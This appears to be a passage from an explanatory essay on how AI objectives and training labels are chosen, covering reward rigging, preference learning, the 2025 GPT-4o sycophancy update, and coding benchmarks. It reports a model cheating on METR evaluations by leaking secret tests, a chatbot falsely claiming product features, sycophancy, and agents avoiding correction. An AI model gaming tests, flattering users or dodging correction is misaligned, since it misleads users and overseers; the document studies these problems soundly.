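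They also simulated the child as an agent on a small grid. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned not to ask. As long as it hadn't asked, its objective was an even mixture of the two rewards, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one. An agent doing ambiguity identification may likewise have a reason to avoid the question that would correct it. Soares raised a similar worry that a system might remove the part of itself that learns from training data if it predicts that new data will lower its ratings of the outcomes it currently favours.

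An unriggable process isn't entirely safe either. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process counts as unriggable. But after the swap it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

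To stop an agent from rigging the process by which it learns its objective, Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the objective to something the agent can't affect. Suppose that in an hour somebody will write the agent's reward function on paper and put it in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise whatever function is in the envelope, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been there had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by interfering. The drawback is that people have to work out a great deal in advance, because a learning process they can change while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable.

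### Treating the stated goal as evidence

If designers can't write a correct reward function, a system could still learn something from the one they did write. This is the idea behind inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. They assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The system then asks which true rewards would have led them to choose it:

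P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

Suppose an admissions committee can tell a system to select on either grades or service, and it chooses grades. The true criterion may be grades alone, service alone or an equal mixture. If selecting on the right one of the two gives a class worth 10, selecting on the wrong one gives a class worth 8, and both do equally well by the mixture, a standard model of noisy choice gives:

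| True criterion | Chance that the committee says "grades" | Probability beforehand | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades alone | 88% | 33% | 59% |
| Equal mixture | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Service alone | 12% | 33% | 8% |

The system now assigns more probability to grades but keeps a substantial probability on the mixture. In the original paper's main example, a designer gives a robot rewards for crossing grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. The stated reward carries no information about lava, so the robot stays uncertain about it and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it.

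The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward and a set of features that includes whatever turns out to matter. How cautious to make the robot is a separate choice. A robot that maximised expected reward might cross the lava, and one that avoided everything unfamiliar would be of little use. The method also assumes that the stated reward is an imperfect expression of a true one. If the committee said "grades" as a compromise between members who wanted different things, there is no single true reward for the 59 per cent to describe.

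### Comparing several decisions at once

*Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) makes much weaker assumptions about what people value. The goal is to find the best decision rule of a given type, such as a simple formula, when the benefit of each decision depends on the case in an unknown way. Records of correct decisions aren't enough, because they don't show which mistakes matter most.

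Suppose experts would admit both Ana and Ben, but every rule the admissions office can use rejects one of them. The office has to ask the experts which rejection would be worse, because asking about each applicant separately shows only that both deserve a place. It can also ask them to compare rejecting Ana with rejecting several applicants like Ben. If rejecting Ana is worse than rejecting five such applicants but not as bad as rejecting six, the office knows that rejecting her is roughly five to six times as bad as rejecting Ben.

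Bhatia and colleagues call a question about k cases a k-comparison. They prove that with error-free answers, the loss from not knowing the utilities shrinks in proportion to 1/k. This loss adds to the usual error from a limited sample. It is also proportional to the share of cases that the best available rule gets wrong, so k-comparisons matter most when some mistakes are unavoidable. The learner needs the utilities only for the cases in its sample, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of cases. But the questions get harder as k grows, and at the extreme a person compares two complete policies and does all the work that the system was supposed to do. Reward models are usually trained on human judgments of which of two answers to one request is better, and in this framework the learner can't infer from such judgments how much each request matters.

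The method needs no prior over utility functions, but it assumes that all the answers come from a single fixed utility, between 0 and 1 for each decision, and that the utilities of separate decisions add up. A college might reasonably want one oboist very much and a second hardly at all, in which case the utilities don't add up. There may also be no single utility if the criterion is undecided. For example, if three committee members rank three possible classes A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent those preferences, even if the committee is asked larger questions.

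### Values that explain other values

None of these methods account for why people value what they do. People usually want good grades for what the grades lead to, and knowing this could help a system predict their values in new situations. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx observes that people care about far more than they can show through their actions, so a system has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He calls this the value generalization problem. Psychologists already model how people explain one another's actions as attempts to get something they value, given what they believe. He proposes explaining values in the same way, as means to more basic values.

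For example, suppose a student values a place at medical school at 10, and good grades raise her chance of a place from 10 to 50 per cent. If she wants good grades only for this purpose, they are worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her. If medical schools started choosing students by lottery, good grades would be worth nothing to her. A system that had learned from labels that good grades are good would keep pursuing them unless it had also learned why she wanted them.

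*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* notes that ordinary utility functions leave out these connections between means and ends. To recover them, a system needs a prior over people's basic values and a good model of their beliefs. It also needs examples in which the means no longer serves the end, such as students whose grades no longer matter. I think this is the most promising of the three responses for an organisation that can't agree on a label, because some disagreements are really about means. If the trustees want rich alumni in order to pay for scholarships, and the faculty want scholarships too, they can settle part of their argument by finding out how much rich alumni give.

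The approach is less useful when people disagree about ends. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) argues that utility functions run into practical and conceptual difficulty when a system must pursue several independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another. The university would face this problem if the faculty valued scholarship for its own sake and the legislature valued nursing for its own sake.

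Soares recognised that operators may not know what they intend, and considered a system that predicts what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Such a system might search for moral arguments that would lead the operators to a stable view. But a powerful search for persuasive arguments could find invalid ones that people can't resist. Asking people to label arguments as valid or invalid doesn't help, because they will label a persuasive enough argument "valid" even if it isn't.

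An undecided criterion also undermines the proposal about the envelope. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the correct reward. If a committee will form its view only by discussing the question, and the system's questions are part of that discussion, those facts don't exist yet. The system could aim for what the committee would have decided on its own, but without the system the committee might never have decided anything.

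## What current AI systems are trained to count as success

Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants train them on judgements and results that they can collect now, without first settling what people value. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such procedure. A model that has already learned from a large body of text first imitates examples of ideal answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers requests, the company's software rates each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines several ratings, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these ratings affect how the finished model behaves.

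Every rating depends on a label, and the main kinds of label differ in who supplies them and how soon:

| Label | Who supplies it | When | What it omits | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise approval | Labellers who compare two answers | On reading the answers | What happens to people who act on the answer, and how much it matters to them | Answers that look good to most labellers |
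| Thumbs-up | Users who choose to click | During the conversation | Users who don't click, and later consequences | Agreeable answers |
| Engagement | Users, through what they share, reply to or watch | Within seconds or minutes | Whether users are glad they saw the post | Posts that provoke a reaction |
| Judgement in hindsight | Real or simulated users | After a real or simulated outcome | Anything that happens later still | Advice that turns out well |
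| Passed tests | A program that runs checks | When the work is finished | Whatever the checks don't cover | Work that passes, honestly or not |
| Rubric score | An expert or a model with a list of qualities | When the work is finished | Qualities missing from the list | Work that does well on the listed qualities |

Engagement mainly trains the systems that rank posts and videos on social media. The other labels train chatbots, coding assistants and robots.

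### Approval from people with different criteria

To train on approval, a company asks labellers to compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. It then fits a reward model, r, which gives every answer a number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

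If two answers have the same reward, labellers should split evenly, because σ(0) is 0.5. If labellers choose one answer over another in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Training minimises the average penalty, where the penalty for each comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below.

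The formula uses a single r for everybody, although labellers may disagree about what makes an answer good. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what a reward model learns when they do. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labellers' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a labeller's income or understanding of the instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by the share of comparisons each one wins, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

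The resulting ranking may not match any labeller's own. Suppose a chatbot can respond to a risky question with a full answer, a hedged answer or a refusal. Sixty labellers judge by completeness and rank the full answer first, the hedged answer second and the refusal last. Another forty judge by caution and rank the hedged answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average | Fitted reward |
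|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 40% against full, 100% against refusal | 70% | 0.31 |
| Full | 60% against hedged, 60% against refusal | 60% | 0 |
| Refusal | 0% against hedged, 40% against full | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model ranks the hedged answer first, the full answer second and the refusal last, an order that neither group holds. Its rewards imply that 58 per cent of labellers would choose the hedged answer over the full one, but only 40 per cent do. If the company had left refusals out of the comparisons, the full answer would have won by 60 to 40. The objective therefore depends partly on which answers the company showed labellers.

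Labellers who understood this could exploit it. If the sixty who want complete answers pretended to prefer refusals to hedged answers, the averages would be 60 per cent for the full answer, 50 for the refusal and 40 for the hedged answer, and these labellers would get their first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known for giving voters a reason to misreport their preferences.

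Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. The paper describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit to each high-income customer (80 per cent of the total) by 1 unit and raises it by 20 units for each of the others. The average benefit rises by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, so the chatbot should mention the grants. But only 20 per cent of comparisons favour mentioning them, so the fitted reward for doing so is 1.4 points lower than for leaving them out.

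Skalse and colleagues found that a judge's mistakes can reveal how much better one answer is than another, but only if all the judgements come from the same reward function. Here the 80–20 split shows only how many people are in each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Fitting numerical ratings by squared error would recover it, but would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be quite dangerous. Pooling does less harm when the hidden differences amount to noise that affects every answer alike, because the reward model's ranking then generally matches the ranking by average benefit.

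They also tested a real case of mixed criteria, a public dataset in which half the comparisons are labeled by which answer is more helpful and half by which is less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and another on both, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safety training.

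| Comparisons used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with labellers on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model fits neither instruction. It accepts harmful answers far more often than a model that matched the harmlessness labels would, because a harmful answer to a jailbreak is usually the more "helpful" one. These reward models date from 2023, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on them.

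A developer can detect such mixtures without knowing which criterion each labeller used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a version of the reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for the value of each answer. Differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The low figure is a sign that something outside the text is affecting people's choices, but it can't show whether completeness or caution should take priority.

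### Thumbs-up and the April 2025 update

Labellers at least follow instructions that the company can revise, whereas users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down apply their own standards, and only some users click at all. OpenAI added these clicks as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

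OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, had together weakened the company's primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial individually. User feedback probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This account doesn't establish that thumbs-up clicks alone caused the problem, and nobody has published an experiment that removes only the clicks.

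Changes to a composite reward can do damage together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the primary signal a weight of 1 − w, the honest answer scores 1 − 0.6w in total and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.2w. The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.375. If w starts at zero, two changes that each add 0.2 to it would pass if the company tested them separately, but together they would raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer would score higher.

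Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision. The user trial had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers and patterns of use, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same label it had used in training. OpenAI already knew that avoiding sycophancy was part of its criterion, because its written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. But it hadn't turned this part into a label, and none of the tests it required before a release measured it.

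### What people engage with and what they say they want

Engagement data takes even less effort from users than a thumbs-up. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would share a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. In earlier experiments at the company, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in date order, so the algorithm was a success if the criterion is time spent.

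*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person, and also gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order, without being told which list each came from. They rated the emotions in each post and their own reactions, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

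The differences below are in standard deviations of the posts in date order:

| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed in the post | +0.23 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

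Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. The comparison partly rules out the explanation that people simply follow angry accounts, because the date-ordered posts came from accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues had also expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed a platform's owners want people to come back. Readers reported more happiness with the ranked posts, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

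In a further, unplanned analysis, the researchers built a third list from the posts each user said they valued most. This list contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user. Stated preferences are also a label, and people's survey answers may describe the reader they would like to be. The audit is strong evidence that engagement and stated preference diverge, but it can't establish which is closer to what is good for a user. It also covers only one platform's algorithm in early 2023.

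### Asking again after the outcome

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the April update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to do this is to ask people to judge an answer after they have seen what it led to.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. In each case, the chatbot sees a table of three products with prices and eight features, and the shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the table. The shopper asks questions and then buys one product or none. The researchers measured the result as follows:

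- If the shopper buys nothing, the utility is 0.
- If the product fails to meet the requirement, the utility is −1.
- If it meets the requirement, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who pays $1,000 when a suitable set costs $800 gets 0.8.

A larger language model played the shopper during training and compared pairs of conversations. It judged one chatbot version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's only after learning how the purchase had turned out. Each version learned from 10,000 comparisons. As training on immediate judgements continued, simulated satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. In one example, the version trained on immediate judgements claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained in hindsight correctly said that none did.

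The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways, about 100 for each:

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 gap between the two immediate ratings is well within the margin of error for groups this small. A company that compared the chatbots by asking users right after the conversation would have had no reason to reject the one that lied. OpenAI's trial of its April update had the same weakness to the extent that it relied on immediate reactions.

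The experiment favours hindsight in one respect, because a buyer finds out at once whether a television has 8K resolution. A student who asks a chatbot which degree to take may not know for twenty years whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with course advice, but their simulation checked courses against stated preferences and didn't follow anyone's career. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold in several stages.

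They argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be accurate. The simulation doesn't take the chatbot's sales talk as input, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by talking more persuasively. This removes the reward for deception but not the simulation's mistakes. If a simulation always left out delivery charges, training would favour recommending products with low prices and expensive delivery, however honestly the chatbot described them.

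Evidence from robotics suggests that such mistakes can be large. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, generated videos of what a robot arm would do under different commands and trained a reward model to judge the results. In tests with a simulated arm, the reward model had to pick the best of five short movements. It picked correctly 30 per cent of the time with only the starting image and the commands, 33 per cent when it also had the generated videos, and 51 per cent with recordings of what the arm actually did. Some generated videos showed a firm grasp when the arm's actual grasp was unstable.

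Kong and colleagues therefore trained a second model to spot movements that the reward model was likely to overrate. Robots that learned from the movements chosen with its help completed 76.25 per cent of their tasks, 3 percentage points more than robots that learned from the original examples. The second model accounted for about half of the improvement. A chatbot's shoppers may be easier to simulate accurately than a robot's grip, so the error may differ in size. But a developer who uses simulated outcomes would be wise to compare some of them with real ones.

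### Passing tests and getting work accepted

Computer code seems to avoid these problems because a program can check it. A developer asks a model to fix a bug, then runs tests on the result. A popular method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the outcome of such checks as the reward. The tests can run millions of times, and flattery doesn't affect their results.

Tests check whether code works, but a software project's maintainers also need to understand the code and change it later. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the projects' own tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the proposed changes and found none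 ready to add to the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the project's tests had missed. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of the four.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with better judges. Four people who maintain three well-known projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems widely used to compare models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency between reviewers. Some rejections were for style, but others were for code that broke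 something else or didn't fix the fault.

To allow for inconsistency in the reviewers' judgements, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent became a score of 50 per cent. Models scored 35 percentage points lower with the reviewers than with the tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. The low acceptance rate for human work also shows that maintainers don't share one exact standard. Acceptance is therefore a noisy label for good code, although it covers more of what maintainers want than the tests do.

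METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets several rounds of review. Newer models may also do better. The results suggest that tests can mislead someone choosing between models, because the errors differed between models. GPT-5, for example, was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

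### Tests that reject correct work

Tests make the opposite mistake too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems in the set that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

- **Tests too narrow (35.5 per cent).** These demand details that a correct solution needn't have. In one case, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A model that fixed the fault with a function of another name would fail.
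- **Tests too wide (18.8 per cent).** These check for work that the description didn't request. One problem came from a change that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one of them.
- **Other flaws (5.1 per cent).**

OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole set is lower. But 59.4 per cent of the 138 audited problems is 82, so at least 16 per cent of all 500 are faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent were. METR checked 27 problems for valid solutions that the tests had rejected and found such a solution in only one, but it covered only three of the twelve projects and didn't concentrate on the hardest problems.

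A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so further progress would increasingly have depended on passing tests that reject good work. A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original solution, so by then the benchmark was partly rewarding memory. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some original solutions or details of the problems word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to an option that the tests required but the description didn't, which it apparently knew from the software's release notes.

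OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A human-supervised automated review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers found 249. Many tests were too strict, but in 9.4 per cent of the tasks the engineers judged the main fault to be that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

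The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from one of its indexes because some models copied the correct solution from a project's history.

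In the earlier formula for wrong yes-or-no labels, α is the share of bad work that passes and β is the share of good work that fails. Both vary from task to task and from model to model, so ranking models by pass rate is unreliable when their scores are close. The same faults would do more harm in training. A model trained on narrow tests would learn to guess the names the test's author had in mind, and one trained on weak tests would learn to stop early.

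### One model, three results

METR (2026) met a harder version of the problem that June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR sums up a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the testing environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

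The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| How METR treats detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

All three rows use the same transcripts, so measuring what the model did more carefully wouldn't settle which row to use. That depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the model will do if left alone with similar work should count cheating as failure, because the user wouldn't get what they asked for. Someone who wants to know whether the model could do the work honestly can't tell from these attempts, because it cheated instead. This is a case of selective labels, like the unknown pass rate of applicants whom a university rejected. Counting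 all these attempts as failures gives a lower estimate, and counting them all as successes gives an upper one. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done about as well on these tasks as on others of similar length, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly where it was stuck.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. After discarding the attempts in which the model cheated, METR had no data on several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. METR nevertheless concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

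Detected cheating is also a label, but training on it is risky because a model that learned to avoid detection would score as well as one that had stopped cheating. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. It also approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer such faults, because that model might have learned to evade monitoring.

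### Rubrics

A rubric scores work on a list of qualities, which can include things that tests miss. METR's staff reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code with a five-item rubric. They gave a 0 or a 1 to each of the main function, the tests, the documentation, the formatting and the general quality of the code. A change counted as complete only if it passed all five.

That rule has a large effect on the result. All 15 changes failed at least three items, nine failed at least four, and three failed all five, so the model scored 0 per cent. If METR had averaged the items, the same reviews would have given it 24 per cent. The stricter rule suits a maintainer deciding whether to accept a change. The average has an advantage for training, because scores that are always zero don't show which attempts were better.

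Averages let strength in one quality make up for weakness in another, which may be unacceptable for something like safety. The rubric in *Trusting Imagined Futures* partly prevents this. It scores a robot's movement from 0 to 1 on progress, correctness of the goal, handling of objects, stability and safety, and combines the scores as

(0.35 × progress + 0.30 × goal + 0.20 × handling + 0.15 × stability) × (0.35 + 0.65 × safety),

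with upper limits for movements that are unsafe or achieve little. Suppose one movement scores 1 on everything except safety, where it scores 0.4, and another scores 0.7 on everything except safety, where it scores 1. The formula gives the first 0.61 and the second 0.70. If safety were simply a fifth of an ordinary weighted average, the first would win by 0.88 to 0.76. The choice between a fast, risky robot and a slower, safe one depends on a multiplication sign.

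Kong and colleagues set the weights in their formula in advance and used that formula to judge whether their reward model had picked the best movement, so the model's accuracy can't show that the weights are right. The robots' success rate is a separate check, but it measures whether they finished the task, not how much safety should count relative to speed.

Someone also has to apply the rubric. In GDPval, another set of tasks that OpenAI uses, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole, which is expensive. A language model could grade far more work, and METR considers it important to find out how well such judges can replace tests on messier tasks. If they work well, the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable code may close as training improves. But a language model that grades finished work has only that work and the rubric as evidence. Like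 the labellers who compare answers, it can reward a convincing but false claim that the documentation is complete unless it has a way to check.

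## Methods for choosing and combining labels

Data scientists in schools and hospitals usually have to build labels from records kept for another purpose, whereas AI companies can pay people to produce new ones. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had built their labels. "Bricolage" means making do with whatever is at hand.

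### How data scientists choose

The interviewees cared whether a label captured the concept they had in mind, which the researchers call validity. They also wanted a label that a model could predict well, that they could explain and maintain easily, that would work at other institutions, and that they could afford to collect. They were much stricter about prediction than about validity. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. They accepted weaker validity if it saved money or if the stakes seemed low. The researchers suggest this is because predictive performance, unlike validity, comes as a single number.

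When a model predicted a label poorly, some interviewees switched to a different label. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but it proved difficult to predict, so they switched to kidney function. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new label, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything useful. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, not to treat patients.

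Other interviewees copied a label from an earlier project. One, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Only one interviewee described abandoning a project over a flawed label. The project's model accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

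*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* reports an experiment on whether software can change such choices. The participants were students who had taken a course or tutorial in machine learning. They had to choose a label for whether the pandemic had harmed a student's academic performance or mental health. They could use any of ten yes-or-no survey answers, or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. Each time they tried a label, the system trained a model and showed its sensitivity, the share of positive cases the model finds.

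Each participant did two tasks with different versions of the system. One version made no recommendations, and the others ranked labels by relevance, by sensitivity or by both. A language model estimated each label's relevance by comparing its wording with that of the goal.

Participants who had no recommendations, or who saw labels ranked by sensitivity, chose labels with higher sensitivity and lower relevance than participants who saw the combined ranking. The average relevance of their labels was more than a standard deviation lower. Those without recommendations started with relevant labels and drifted towards labels that the model predicted well. They don't seem to have noticed the loss of relevance, because participants rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever version they used.

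The relevance measure is biased towards the versions that displayed it, but the pattern was the same when the researchers used participants' own judgements of relevance. Every version trained models quickly, so the experiment can't show that speed caused the drift. Sensitivity is also easy to maximise, since a model that flags everyone finds every positive case. Experts who know what makes a model useful might drift less than the students did.

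### Checking whether a label measures the concept

Social scientists have tests for whether a measure captures a concept. Guerdan and colleagues connect their interviewees' habits to these tests, drawing on papers by Jacobs and Wallach and by Coston and others that apply them to algorithms. An analyst needs a written definition of the concept, a candidate label and people who know the field. An admissions office could ask these questions about its service index:

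| Check | What it asks | Question about the service index |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the label look right at a glance? | Do career aid workers score higher than people who have done no public service? |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concept? | Does it count unpaid care for relatives? |
| Divergent validity | Does it also pick up unrelated things? | Do some people score highly because they can afford to work for nothing? |
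| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Will applicants join charity boards just to raise their scores? |

The checks produce a list of faults and sometimes a better label. One interviewee wrote a rule to define animal diseases, read the notes on misclassified animals with a vet, and revised the rule, repeating the process 20 to 30 times. Another measured "academic work ethic" as the gap between a student's actual grades and the grades predicted from their test scores. Students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework, and the measure also correlated with staying in college and graduating. These results are some evidence for the measure, although a night job could also lower a student's grades and chance of graduating, even if the student works hard.

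These checks can't choose between good measures of different things, such as learning and service.

### Comparing who gets in

The office can train a model on each label before arguing about which to use, and see which decisions depend on the choice. Suppose it has two places and three applicants, with predictions on a common scale from 0 to 10. The faculty would give grades 50 per cent of the weight, income 20 per cent and service 30 per cent. The legislature would give grades 20 per cent, income 20 per cent and service 60 per cent.

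| Applicant | Grades | Income | Service | Faculty's total | Legislature's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Noah | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Omar | 4 | 3 | 9 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Maya gets a place under every weighting, although she doesn't come first on any of the three labels. Noah outscores her only if service has less than a third of the weight, and Omar outscores her only if it has more than half, so they can't both outscore her.

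The other place requires a decision about values. Noah leads Omar by 5 points on grades and 5 on income, and trails by 7 on service, so he wins if service has less than 5/12 (about 42 per cent) of the weight. The split of the remaining weight between grades and income doesn't affect the result, so the committee can discuss only whether service deserves more than 5/12.

This is a small case of multi-target multiplicity. As in the hospital data, agreement between the labels supports choosing Maya only to the extent that the labels themselves are good.

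### Composites and their weights

The totals in the last two columns are composites, and their weights are hard to justify. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) lists some common approaches. An analyst can weight every component equally, choose the weights that best predict a trusted measure of well-being if one exists, or derive the weights from how the components vary together.

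The last approach, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum that varies most between people, so it favours outcomes that rise and fall together. Applied to the correlations for Michigan's law graduates of the 1970s, it gives relative weights of 1 for law school grades, 0.86 for income and −0.25 for service. A graduate would lose points for free legal work because people in that sample who did more of it tended to have lower grades. The weights describe a pattern in the data and don't measure what any of the outcomes is worth.

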